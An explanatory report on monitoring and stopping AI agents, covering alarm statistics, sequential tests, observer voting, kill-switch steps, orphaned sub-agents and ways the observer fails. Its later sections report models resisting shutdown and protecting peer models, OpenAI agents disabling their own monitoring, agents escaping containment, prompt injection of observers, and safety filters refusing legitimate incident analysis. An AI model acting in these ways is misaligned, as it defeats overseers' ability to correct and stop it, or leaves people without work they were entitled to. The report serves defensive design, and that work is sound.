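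Doctors, however, tend to want more certainty than the calculation requires. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when doctors treat suspected tuberculosis without a conclusive test. The calculated threshold was usually around a 2 to 3 percent chance of tuberculosis, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. One possible reason is that they feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. An engineer might dismiss an 8 percent alarm for the same reason, so the company should work out its threshold before the alarms arrive.

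It also has to convert scores into probabilities. An observer that rates a run 90 out of 100 for danger has not shown that the run is 90 percent likely to be harmful. The company has to check recorded runs to see how much more often harmful runs get that score than harmless ones do. It can then use Bayes' rule:

*odds of harm after the evidence = odds before × (how common the evidence is in harmful runs ÷ how common it is in harmless runs)*

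In the example, the odds that a run is harmful start at 1 to 999. An alarm is 90 times as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones, so it raises the odds to 90 to 999, which is the same 8 percent probability as before. This is an average over all alarms. Runs that barely cross the observer's threshold are less likely to be harmful than runs with extreme scores, and the company could respond differently to the two groups.

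### Why repeated checks multiply false alarms

In the example, the observer judged each run once. An observer that can stop a run partway through has to check it repeatedly, and each check can raise a false alarm. If each check has a false-alarm rate of f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that with a 5 percent rate per check, this chance is 22.6 percent after 5 checks, 40.1 percent after 10 and 64.2 percent after 20.

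If the company's observer had a 1 percent false-alarm rate per check and made 20 checks per run, it would wrongly flag 18 percent of harmless runs, or about 1,800 a day. Even if it still caught 9 harmful runs, only about 0.5 percent of its alarms would be real. That is below the 1 percent threshold, so stopping on every alarm would now lose money. Checks on the same run tend to repeat the same errors, so the number of false alarms would probably be lower than this. A vendor that quotes a false-alarm rate should still say whether it is per action or per run.

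Gao's experiments also show why a good ranking score isn't enough. One monitor, which predicted whether an agent would act on a prompt injection, had an AUROC of 0.92, so it usually ranked dangerous attempts above safe ones. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. When Gao set the threshold to allow false alarms in no more than 5 percent of cases, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases that included a dangerous attempt, because the highest-scoring safe attempts had pushed the threshold too high.

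### Sequential tests

A company can control false alarms over a whole run by basing the threshold on whole past runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) records the highest suspicion score that each successful past run reached at any step, then chooses a threshold that few of those runs would have crossed. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent, a company needs at least 59 harmless past runs, or 299 for a limit of 1 percent. A low false-alarm rate does not show how many harmful runs the observer will catch.

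This method controls false alarms, but the company still needs a score that rises quickly when something is wrong. It can build one with sequential testing, a branch of statistics for data that arrive one piece at a time, by treating the evidence as a series of bets.

Suppose the observer marks 5 percent of the steps in harmless runs as suspicious and 25 percent of those in harmful runs. It starts each run with $1 of imaginary money and bets that the run is harmful. A suspicious step multiplies the money by 25/5, or 5, and an ordinary step multiplies it by 75/95, or about 0.79. The bet is fair in a harmless run, because the average multiplier is 1, but the money tends to grow in a harmful one.

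If the observer stops a run when it reaches $100, it will wrongly stop at most 1 percent of harmless runs, however many steps they have. If it stopped more, its average winnings on harmless runs would exceed the $1 it started with, which is impossible in a fair game. More generally, by Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning $1 into $1/α in a fair game is at most α. Three suspicious steps in a row bring the observer to $125, so it stops the run. An early false alarm fades if ordinary steps follow, so after two suspicious steps and six ordinary ones the observer has only about $6.

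The guarantee holds only if the observer has the true odds, and in practice it has only estimates. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the odds from past runs, then use the first method to set a final threshold that allows for errors in those estimates. Across six datasets and three agents, this approach controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than using the scores directly.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) proves that monitors lose no power by restricting themselves to bets, but how quickly they detect a problem depends on how well they bet. In one example, the best bets of a certain type would have raised the alarm after about 380 steps, while a monitor that had to learn its bets took about 1,200.

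### Learn then Bet

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to coding agents. The researchers wanted to stop runs that were going to fail, whether or not they were harmful. An agent running on a small model, Ministral 3 8B, attempted 300 software tasks. The researchers used 180 of the runs to build the monitor and the other 120 to test it.

The researchers first built a pool of 5,356 simple conditions, such as whether the agent had repeated a failed action. A search program then combined ten of these into seven rules, aiming for rules that apply at a small share of steps in successful runs and a large share in failing ones. The monitor fires at any step where at least one rule applies. The rules separated successful from failing runs only modestly, as measured by the share of steps so far at which the monitor had fired. Throughout the period when the monitor could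 act, this share stayed at or below 68 percent in at least 31 of the 34 successful training runs, and at or above 88 percent in at least 59 of the 146 failing runs. The researchers set the reference level p₀ at the midpoint, 78 percent.

The evidence E starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by:

*e^(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀·e^λ)*

X is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the bet. The researchers set λ to about 0.33, so a step where the monitor fires raises the evidence, E, by 6.6 percent, and any other step cuts it by 23 percent. The increases and cuts balance when the monitor fires on 78 percent of steps. The system stops the run once E reaches 1/α, but never before step 50. The researchers set α to 1 percent, so E had to reach 100, which takes 73 steps even if the monitor fires at every step.

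The basic guarantee concerns runs that don't need to be stopped. If, in all but a share ε of them, the monitor's average chance of firing stays at or below p₀ throughout the period when it can act, the chance of wrongly stopping such a run is at most ε + α. A further guarantee includes an allowance for the limited sample from which the researchers learned the rules and p₀. For example, if this allowance is 2 percent, setting α to 1 percent limits false stops to 3 percent.

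The further guarantee needs two assumptions:

- Exchangeability: within each group, successful or failing, future runs must resemble past ones closely enough that their order would make no difference to the statistics. An update to the workers' model or a new kind of task could break this.
- Stability: swapping some training runs for others must not change the monitor's behaviour much. If a few unusual runs determined the rules, good results on the training data would be a poor guide to the next run.

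In the test, the system stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones. This saved 34 percent of the tokens and raised the share of successes among the runs that finished from 18 to 22 percent. The false-stop rate was 13.6 percent, although α was 1 percent. This is consistent with the theory, because α covers only the betting. The full guarantee is much looser than 1 percent, because the researchers let a tenth of the successful training runs exceed the limit for p₀ and had only 34 successful runs to learn from. The test also had too few successful runs to estimate the false-stop rate precisely.

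Even careful accounting of the evidence can't separate a run that would fail from one that would succeed if the monitor's rules respond to both in the same way. In one test run, the agent kept trying to edit text that wasn't in the file, and it would have failed. In another, the agent had already made a useful change to a default setting and would have succeeded. The monitor fired at every step of both runs, so the evidence was identical and the system stopped both at step 73.

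An observer that watches for harmful actions also may not be able to wait 50 steps. The method suits problems that build up, such as an agent going in circles or drifting from its task. If the deployer can delete the customer database with a single command, the observer has to judge that command before it runs.

### Letting several observers vote

The company could also reduce errors by requiring several observers to agree, though the effect depends on the voting rule. OpenAI may already be able to do this, since a reply in the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents* describes checking each run several times with different monitors, including older models.

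Suppose each observer misses 10 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If the observers err independently and either of two can stop the run, misses fall to 1 percent, but false stops nearly double to 1.99 percent. If both must agree, false stops almost disappear, but a harmful run continues if either observer misses it. With three observers and a majority rule, both kinds of error are less common than with a single observer.

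But observers don't err independently, as the shared-error formula showed. To see the effect on votes, suppose that all the observers give the same verdict, right or wrong, on 26 percent of runs and err independently on the rest. This gives each pair an error correlation of 0.26, the lower of the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for models from different families.

| Who can stop a run | Misses, independent | False stops, independent | Misses, correlated | False stops, correlated |
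|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observer | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1% | 1.99% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Both of two, together | 19% | 0.01% | 16.7% | 0.27% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 4.7% | 0.28% |

Correlation between the observers most increases the type of error the vote was supposed to prevent. When either observer can stop a run, correlation more than triples the misses. When both must agree, it makes false stops 27 times as common, although it slightly reduces misses.

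At the earlier prices, one observer's misses and false stops would cost the company about $400,000 a day. Either rule for two observers would cost about the same, because it reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Stopping the agents when two of three observers warn would cost about $62,000 a day if the observers' errors were independent and $150,000 if they were correlated. The saving is large even with correlated errors, but it depends on how the errors overlap. With the same pairwise correlation, the three observers could miss as many as 10 percent of harmful runs if their errors mostly came in pairs, with a different pair wrong each time. The company would need to test all three together to measure this overlap.

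### The precedent in industrial protection systems

Industrial plants, where a false shutdown is expensive, have used this kind of voting in their protection systems for decades. *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) describes two-of-three voting as common in the process industry. According to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, two-of-three voting is meant to tolerate both failures that would prevent a needed shutdown and failures that would cause an unnecessary one.

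Engineers don't assume that the three channels fail independently. They make an allowance for common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components at about the same time. The usual allowance is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with the others. If a component fails at a rate λ, engineers treat (1 − β)·λ as independent and β·λ as shared. (This λ is a failure rate and has nothing to do with the size of a bet.)

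In the formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), the independent part of the failure probability is three times as large when any two of three channels must agree as when either of two can act, assuming the same components. The common-cause part is the same in both cases. In the table of observers, verdicts that all the observers share also account for the same 2.6 percentage points of the misses under both rules. Changing the voting rule doesn't reduce those misses, so the company has to find out what the observers have in common.

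Industry has tended to make the allowance too small. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and recommended beta factors of 11 to 20 percent for the main types of equipment, where a standard handbook had assumed 5 to 7 percent. A few large events make such estimates uncertain. Of 54 dangerous failures in level sensors, 13 came from three shared events, and one event disabled nine sensors. The same data gave a beta factor of 13 to 24 percent, depending on the method.

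In the simple model above, the correlation of 0.26 plays the same role as β. By that measure, AI models from different families may share more of their failures than industrial components do, although a wrong answer to a factual question is a very different kind of failure from a stuck valve.

Sometimes the shared cause lies outside the components. During a fire at one facility, several shutdown valves closed too slowly. Hauge and colleagues report that one hydraulic unit powered all of these valves, and that a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. Similarly, three observers from three providers could fail together if they all read the same incomplete log.

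Using different kinds of components helps, but Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians become less familiar with each device when a plant has many kinds, which can lead to human error. In *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis*, Nero (2025) calculated that accounting for differences between channels lowers the common-cause allowance by 4 to 28 percent in several case studies, so most of the allowance remains.

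### Pausing first

The cost threshold assumed that the observer must either stop a run or let it continue. If it can pause the run while somebody looks, a third option opens up. Suppose a pause and an engineer's review cost $100 together, and the engineer wrongly releases 5 percent of harmful runs and wrongly stops 5 percent of harmless ones. The expected cost of each response to an 8 percent alarm is then:

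| Response | If the harm is $200,000 | If the harm is $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Let the run continue | $16,500 | $165,000 |
| Pause and let the engineer decide | $1,000 | $8,500 |
| Stop at once | $1,800 | $1,800 |

Pausing is best in the first case because it avoids most false stops. In the second case, the observer should stop the run at once, because even a 5 percent chance that the engineer wrongly releases a harmful run is too high.

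The tuberculosis review by de Rooij and colleagues gives formulas for this three-way choice, in which a doctor can wait, order a test or treat immediately. If the reviewer misses a share m of harmful runs and wrongly stops a share f of harmless ones, reviewing is better than the other two options when p lies between:

*f·C / (f·C + (1 − m)·H)* and *(1 − f)·C / ((1 − f)·C + m·H)*

With the company's figures and $200,000 of harm, the limits are about 0.05 percent and 16 percent. These formulas leave out the $100 cost of the review, and including it narrows the range to 0.1 to 15 percent. Below that range the run should continue, and above it the observer should stop the run without waiting.

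The main difficulty is staffing. If each review takes 15 minutes, 109 alarms a day need about 27 hours of an engineer's time. The company might have a second observer first dismiss the alarms it judges false. If the two observers' errors have a correlation of 0.26, this would cut the queue to about 35 alarms a day, but it would also release two more harmful runs every three days, at a cost of more than $130,000 a day. The engineers' reviews cost far less, so the second observer should only sort the queue by urgency, and people should decide which alarms to dismiss.

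OpenAI now uses a pause in this way. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the whole course of a long session and can pause it and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately set the first version to pause readily, and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. Starting with a low threshold makes sense when a pause causes little disruption, because the false alarms provide data for setting a better threshold. But a user who wants the job finished may dismiss an alarm too quickly, so the 5 percent error rate in the example may be too low.

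The company also has to decide what happens when nobody responds to a warning. If the suspicion remains at a set deadline, the pause should become a stop, because resuming by default would let the agents continue whenever a correct warning went unanswered.

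## What happens when the agents are stopped

An agent consists of a model and a program that carries out the model's tool calls. At the example company, the program runs on the company's own machines, while the model runs at provider A and serves many other customers. The company can therefore stop the deployer without affecting the model, but it also has to stop anything the deployer has started.

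Suppose the deployer is introducing the new address page one evening. It has started a script on the database server that moves 100,000 customer addresses from an old table to a new one, deleting each old entry as it goes. It has launched two sub-agents (agents working under it) to check foreign addresses. It has also scheduled a job to delete the backup at 2 a.m. The observer detects that the script is dropping flat numbers. Nobody answers its warning by the deadline, so it orders a stop.

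### The steps of a stop

Six steps can contribute to the stop. Each leaves something running if the company does nothing else:

| Step | What it achieves | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| End the deployer's process | The deployer's own program stops | The script, the sub-agents and the 2 a.m. job |
| Revoke its credentials | It can't log in again, even if something restarts it | Sessions that are already open, and sub-agents with their own credentials |
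| Cut its network access | It can't reach the database or send data out | Programs on other machines, including the script |
| Refuse further model calls | It can't plan anything new | The script, which needs no model |
| Cancel scheduled jobs | The backup survives the night | Everything that is already running |
| Stop the sub-agents | The address checks end | The deployer, which can start new ones |

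Ending the process would not be enough, because the script would keep damaging addresses. Lu describes the same problem in tests of risky agents, which may have delegated work, scheduled a task or launched an independent program before anyone stops them.

Revoking an agent's credentials can take longer than it sounds, because many systems check its identity once and then issue an access token, which is a temporary pass. Okta, which sells identity management, explains that administrators have to disable three components to keep an agent from obtaining new access tokens. Existing tokens stay valid until they expire or somebody explicitly revokes them. If tokens last an hour and the deployer agent makes a call every five seconds, it could make 720 more calls after the company disables it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared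 for the Australian government, therefore says that a change of permissions must interrupt agents in the middle of a task, because checking permissions only at the start isn't enough.

The order of the steps matters because stopping an agent can trigger more work. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The company has to disable that task before it stops the agent. It should also block new agents and jobs before cancelling existing ones, or the deployer may replace those it cancels. After that, withdrawing write access to the database probably limits the damage fastest, provided this also ends open sessions.

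To do all this in seconds, the company needs a list of what to stop. Lu proposes logging all the work each agent starts or delegates, and the permissions it uses, in a record the agents can't edit. A shutdown controller, the program that carries out the stop, then works through this list. The list will have gaps if the deployer can start jobs outside the system that records them.

Somebody also has to check that the stop worked. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) includes this among the questions to settle when ordering a shutdown. In the example, the database's own log should show no further changes by the script, and the scheduler should show no job at 2 a.m. Both checks are needed because the deployer's silence would be little proof that the stop worked.

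### Orphaned agents

If the company stops only the deployer, its two sub-agents become orphans, which keep running with no supervisor. Reid and colleagues treat this as a failure to keep track of agents and recommend three controls.

In a recursive shutdown, each agent that is shutting down signals its sub-agents to do the same, and they signal any agents they have started, and so on. This works well for an orderly stop, but a parent agent that has crashed or is ignoring instructions may never send the signal. It is safer for the shutdown controller to stop every agent on its own list and use the agents' signals only as a backup.

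A limit on lifespan stops orphaned sub-agents that the controller doesn't know about. If every sub-agent expires after half an hour, no orphan can run longer than that. Something outside the agent has to enforce the limit, because an agent that could extend its own lifespan could run indefinitely. With a half-hour limit, a sub-agent doing a legitimate two-hour task will need renewals or will lose its work.

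Capping the number of sub-agents and their call rates limits how much orphans can do before the half-hour limit ends them. If every agent could start two more without a cap, the tenth generation alone would have 1,024 agents. With a cap of 20 sub-agents, each allowed 60 calls an hour, orphans could make at most 600 calls in that half hour. Reid and colleagues suggest that the platform set ceilings on concurrent sub-agents, call rates and computing resources.

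All three controls work best when every agent has its own identity. If the planner, coder and deployer share one account, the company can't revoke the deployer's access without stopping the other two. The controls also depend on one organisation governing all the agents. If the planner has passed work to another firm's agent, the company can close its own systems to that agent, but only the other firm can shut it down.

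### Keeping the switch out of the agents' reach

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop in a message. This may work when the agent is working properly, but a company needs its kill switch most when an agent is stuck, mistaken or following an intruder's instructions. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. These people were trying to correct the agents, not shut them down, but the case shows how little a message can achieve once agents have settled on a false belief.

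The switch should therefore act on things the agents depend on but can't control, such as the service that issues credentials, the network equipment and the machines that run their programs. This is harder to arrange for the deployer than for the coder, because the deployer needs broad rights over live servers to do its job. If those rights include changing the firewall or the shutdown controller, the deployer can undo its own stop. The company has to put these systems under an account that none of the worker agents can use.

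A stop can still be more orderly if the agent cooperates. The controller could give the deployer 30 seconds to finish its current batch of addresses, then shut it down regardless of its reply. In this case the batch is causing the damage, so the controller should shut the deployer down immediately.

### When a stop does harm

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik, who calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". A kill switch may not reverse data access, system changes, messages or transactions. Lu adds that shutdown affects only activity the operator still controls. If the deployer has already emailed customers to confirm their damaged addresses, the company can send a correction but can't take back the emails.

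A stop can also cause harm. When the script halts, 60,000 addresses are in the new table and 40,000 are still in the old one. If the shop's website reads only the new table, it has no addresses for the other 40,000 customers. Their parcels can't go out, which is worse for them in the short run than a missing flat number.

The coder could have avoided this by having the script copy all the addresses, check the copy, switch the website to the new table and delete the old entries last. A stop before the deletion would then leave the old table complete. For smaller jobs, a database transaction gives similar protection by making a group of changes take effect together or not at all, but moving all 100,000 addresses in one transaction might keep customers from editing their addresses while it ran.

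In engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a system can wait without doing harm. The reactor programs that Bishop reviewed had one, since they could shut the reactor down whenever their outputs disagreed. An agent chain has no single safe state, and halting it at an arbitrary moment may not be safe, so the company has to define a safe state for each kind of job. For the deployer, it might be a website running its last working version, a database with every address in one table, and no jobs waiting.

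Stopping more agents makes safe states harder to arrange. Feldgoise and colleagues note that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage, and recommend looking for the least disruptive one that will halt the incident. Stopping the whole fleet because of the address script would also halt the agents that answer customers' questions about lost parcels, at a time when more customers have reason to ask.

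### Rollback and restart

After the agents are stopped, the company has to repair the data. Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks so that agents can return to the last good state. They also want human reviewers to have the authority to roll back staged actions and switch the work to a manual process.

The surviving backup makes a rollback possible, but restoring all of it could do more damage. If the backup was made at 6 p.m. and the stop came at 8, restoring everything would erase two hours of customers' own changes. The company would do better to restore only the addresses that the script altered, which requires a log of which ones it changed.

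Rolling back the agents creates a different problem, because it doesn't undo their actions in the outside world. A deployer agent restored to its state at 6 p.m. has no record of the emails it sent at 7, and may send them again. The company can reduce this risk by giving each email or payment a unique number, so the service handling it ignores repeats.

Restarting the agents unchanged could also bring the fault back. Lu warns that saved instructions, shared memory and altered settings can affect other agents after a run has ended. In AI Village, every agent that came across the empty file concluded from it that the contact list was real. If the file and the agents' memories had been kept, a restart would probably have set off the search again.

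In a controlled restart, the company would first correct the script that caused the problem, remove any files or memories that contain the mistake, and issue new credentials. It could then bring back the planner and coder, which can't change the live database, and let the deployer run on a copy of the data. The deployer would regain access to the real addresses only after the observer and an engineer had checked the results.

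### If the observer stops working

The observer can also fail during a run. A fail-open design lets the agents continue unwatched, which keeps the business running. A fail-closed design halts them, so every fault in the observer causes an interruption.

A company can build a fail-closed design with a keep-alive signal, a message sent at regular intervals. If the messages stop, the agents halt. This resembles a watchdog timer, except that the signal comes from the observer rather than the system being monitored. The signal should go to the gateway that handles the agents' requests. If it went to the deployer, which then had to halt itself when the signal stopped, the design would again depend on the deployer's cooperation. Axios describes a 2024 proposal to apply a similar idea to hardware, using chips that need valid authorisation to run.

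How long the gateway waits before halting the agents is a compromise between false halts and the time agents can run unwatched. Suppose the observer sends a signal every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, and the network loses 1 percent of them at random. A gateway that halts the agents after one missing signal would halt them wrongly about 86 times a day. If it waits for three missing signals in a row, a false halt happens about once in four months, but the agents can run unwatched for up to about 30 seconds. Real network faults tend to come in bursts, so false halts would be more common than that. When it halts the agents, the gateway also has to reject access tokens issued earlier, or the agents will carry on until those expire.

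The observer's signal should show that it is reading the records, because a program can keep sending messages after its main work has stalled. The observer could include in each signal the number of the last log entry it has judged. If the observer falls hundreds of entries behind, the gateway can pause the agents even if the signals are arriving on time.

Lu recommends the fail-closed approach for tests of risky agents, meaning that a run must stop if adequate monitoring is lost. For agents in production, Lu says the choice between human review and shutdown should depend on how severe and urgent the risk is.

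That choice is closer in production. In the earlier alarm example, the observer caught nine harmful runs among 10,000 a day. If it is down 1 percent of the time, 100 runs a day go unwatched, including on average 0.09 harmful runs that it would have caught. At $200,000 per harmful run, the expected loss is $18,000 a day. Halting all 100 runs is worthwhile only if it costs less than $180 per run. A pause of a few minutes probably costs less than that, but abandoning a run would cost $2,000, the price used earlier.

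This calculation assumes that the observer fails at random. If an intruder has switched it off, the runs that follow are far more likely to be harmful, and halting them is clearly right. The company usually can't tell at first which has happened. A sensible compromise is to block actions that are hard to reverse (fail closed) and allow the rest (fail open). While the observer is down, the coder could go on drafting, but the deployer could not delete or publish anything.

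### Two commercial kill switches

Companies can now buy kill switches for agents. Two prominent ones, from MuleSoft and CrowdStrike, act mainly on the agent's access to its model.

MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, makes the switch mentioned earlier that has several levels of stop. According to Axios, the company claims that its kill order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, MuleSoft's product documentation, describes one component that monitors traffic between agents and models and flags suspicious behaviour. A separate component, Agent Kill Switch, blocks a chosen agent's identity at a model proxy, a gateway that the agent's model calls pass through. A person must review the flag and confirm the quarantine, and can later restore access.

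The block works only at proxies where the company has applied it, and only if both components identify the agent in the same way. A mistake in the settings could leave an agent running after someone presses the switch, so the company should test the switch on a harmless agent before needing it.

CrowdStrike, a security company, released its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of a product called Falcon Guardian. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the version available that day blocks an agent's access to models through a connected gateway. The announcement that Slashdot quotes describes a switch that can terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its network access. According to EconoTimes, the company was still developing wider controls and planned to add termination on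 the agent's own machine "soon", without giving a date. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the release as control over model access and a foundation for coordinated containment.

In September 2026, SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* described Falcon Guardian as software that finds agents inside a company and shuts down those the security team has not approved. Stopping an approved agent that has gone wrong is a different task, because the company has deliberately given that agent access to its systems.

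In the address example, blocking model access through either product would stop the deployer from planning anything new. The script would keep moving addresses and the 2 a.m. job would still delete the backup, because neither needs a model. The company would have to carry out the other steps itself.

Both products also rely on a person to trigger the stop, so buying one does not give the observer the authority to shut agents down. If the script damages 1,000 addresses a minute and the engineer takes 15 minutes to respond, the delay leaves 15,000 more addresses to repair.

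These accounts come mainly from the makers and describe what the switches are meant to do more than how reliably they do it. Analysts cited by Slashdot expect CrowdStrike's effectiveness to become clear only after extensive use in live systems. A useful independent test would set up an agent with scripts, scheduled jobs and sub-agents already running, press the switch without warning, and measure how long each of them continued, since they may keep running after the agent stops answering.

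### Containment or a kill switch

Some critics think companies should focus on containment instead of kill switches. The opinion piece *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) sums up the view as "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." Containment means restricting in advance what an agent can access or do, for instance by running it in a closed environment or denying it permission to delete records.

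This priority makes sense because a kill switch does nothing until somebody or something detects a problem, and by then it may be too late to undo the harm. A deployer without permission to delete the backup can't delete it, even if the observer misses the scheduled job. Lu likewise concludes that keeping agents under test from escaping is all the more important because shutdown can't necessarily reverse outside effects.

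But containment can fail, as it did before OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad kill switches and more coordination. Containment also has to let agents do useful work. A deployer needs to be able to change the live website, so some dangerous permissions will remain.

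The two protections also make each other more effective. Containment keeps an agent's work in places the company controls, where it can be stopped. When harm builds up steadily, the damage is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time until the stop. If the database accepted at most 100 address changes a minute from the deployer and its script, a stop after 15 minutes would leave up to 1,500 addresses to repair. Halving either the limit or the delay would halve that number.

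Stopping an agent quickly helps much less when one action does most of the damage, such as when the deployer makes a folder of customer addresses public. For such actions, the company has to rely on containment or prior approval.

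## How the observer itself can fail

A deployer that needs the observer's approval before publishing a folder depends on a model with its own provider, settings and update schedule. Besides making ordinary detection errors, that model may decline to act, stop running, change without notice or halt work that should have continued.

### Unwillingness to stop another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that eight leading models often failed to carry out tasks that would have shut another model down. An observer with this tendency could recognise a harmful run and still not stop it.

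It is unclear how far such staged results carry over to real work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a similar experiment on models' own shutdown. Three of the thirteen models tested kept working through a shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. A plain instruction to comply cut this to 2 percent or less in two of the three. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining to them how or why to shut down. Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task in which nothing harmful was at stake.

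*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports another DeepMind finding, that models in tests almost stopped protecting themselves once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of their goal. Businesses rarely write prompts that stress a goal this way. But Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, told Kahn that the study's prompts didn't do so either, so such wording doesn't explain its results.

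*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios but could not confirm its size. Its rates for two models were within 10 percentage points of the published ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The replication also tested four models with the other AI replaced by a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as the AI, which looks more like a general reluctance to harm a colleague than loyalty among AI systems.

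Records of real use give only a rough check. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a think tank's review of 180,000 transcripts, which found 698 cases of AI systems acting against users' intentions, deceptively or covertly. That rate, about 4 in 1,000, covers every kind of misbehaviour, so it can't show how often an observer would hold back from shutting down another agent.

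The company can test whether its own observer is biased against shutting the workers down. It could replay recorded runs that should have been stopped, telling the observer in half of them that its verdict will shut the workers down and in the other half that its verdict will only be logged. If the observer finds less harm when told that a shutdown will follow, it has this bias.

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding the identity of the monitored models from the observer. The replication suggests that hiding their shared history may matter more, because models also protected humans, and protected peers more if they had worked well with them. The company could therefore clear the observer's memory of earlier runs before each review. It could also ask the observer only for facts, such as whether anyone approved a deletion, and let the shutdown controller decide what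 to do. The DeepMind results on clear instructions suggest explaining why a stop is necessary instead. The replay test would show which of these remedies works better.

### Refusal to read the evidence

After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried leading models hosted by commercial providers, whose safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

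An observer at provider B could meet the same obstacle, and a filter is most likely to block the records that most clearly show an attack. If the company's software treats every reply except "harmful" as approval, a refusal lets the action through. The software should instead treat a refusal as a warning, pause the run and send the record to a second model.

Hugging Face recommends having a capable model vetted and ready to run in-house before an incident. That model would also need to be tested as an observer, because analysing a finished attack is different from deciding whether to interrupt a run.

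### Misleading text and altered settings

Prompt injections can mislead an observer as well as a worker. The company can limit the damage by letting the observer add restrictions but never lift them. A misled observer may then fail to give a warning, but it can't grant the deployer a permission the company has withheld.

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine tasks had weakened its internal safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

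*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had seen several cases in which an agent remained monitored but the software it launched did not. OpenAI has now specifically instructed Auto-review to block attempts to disable monitoring. It plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to terminate workloads that don't meet this requirement.

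The change to Auto-review still relies on one model to detect when another changes the monitoring. Denying the agents write access to the monitoring settings is safer because it works whatever their reasons for changing them. The system that launches new jobs should also attach the monitoring to them, so that agents can't leave it out.

### Silence and unannounced changes

Keep-alive signals and a decision on whether to fail open or closed deal with an observer that goes silent. An observer that keeps running but starts to judge differently is harder to notice. In an example from the replication of the peer-preservation study, the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged set-up and got different results from those they had published. The replicators suspect that the provider changed something, but outsiders can't confirm it.

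A rise in the observer's false-alarm rate is easier to notice than a rise in its miss rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs a day, 10 of them harmful, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1 to 3 percent would produce about 200 extra alarms a day. If the miss rate doubled from 10 to 20 percent, only one more harmful run a day would get through, and it would not set off an alarm.

The company therefore has to deliberately look for new misses. Suppose it gives each new version of the observer 100 harmful test cases drawn at random from a large collection, and rejects the version if it misses 16 or more. A version with the old 10 percent miss rate would fail this test about 4 percent of the time, while one with a 20 percent miss rate would fail about 87 percent.

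This works only if the company knows when a new version arrives. Some providers let customers choose a fixed version until the provider retires it. An open-weight model on the company's own machines changes only when the company changes it.

### When the monitor does the damage

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally and needed repair by hand.

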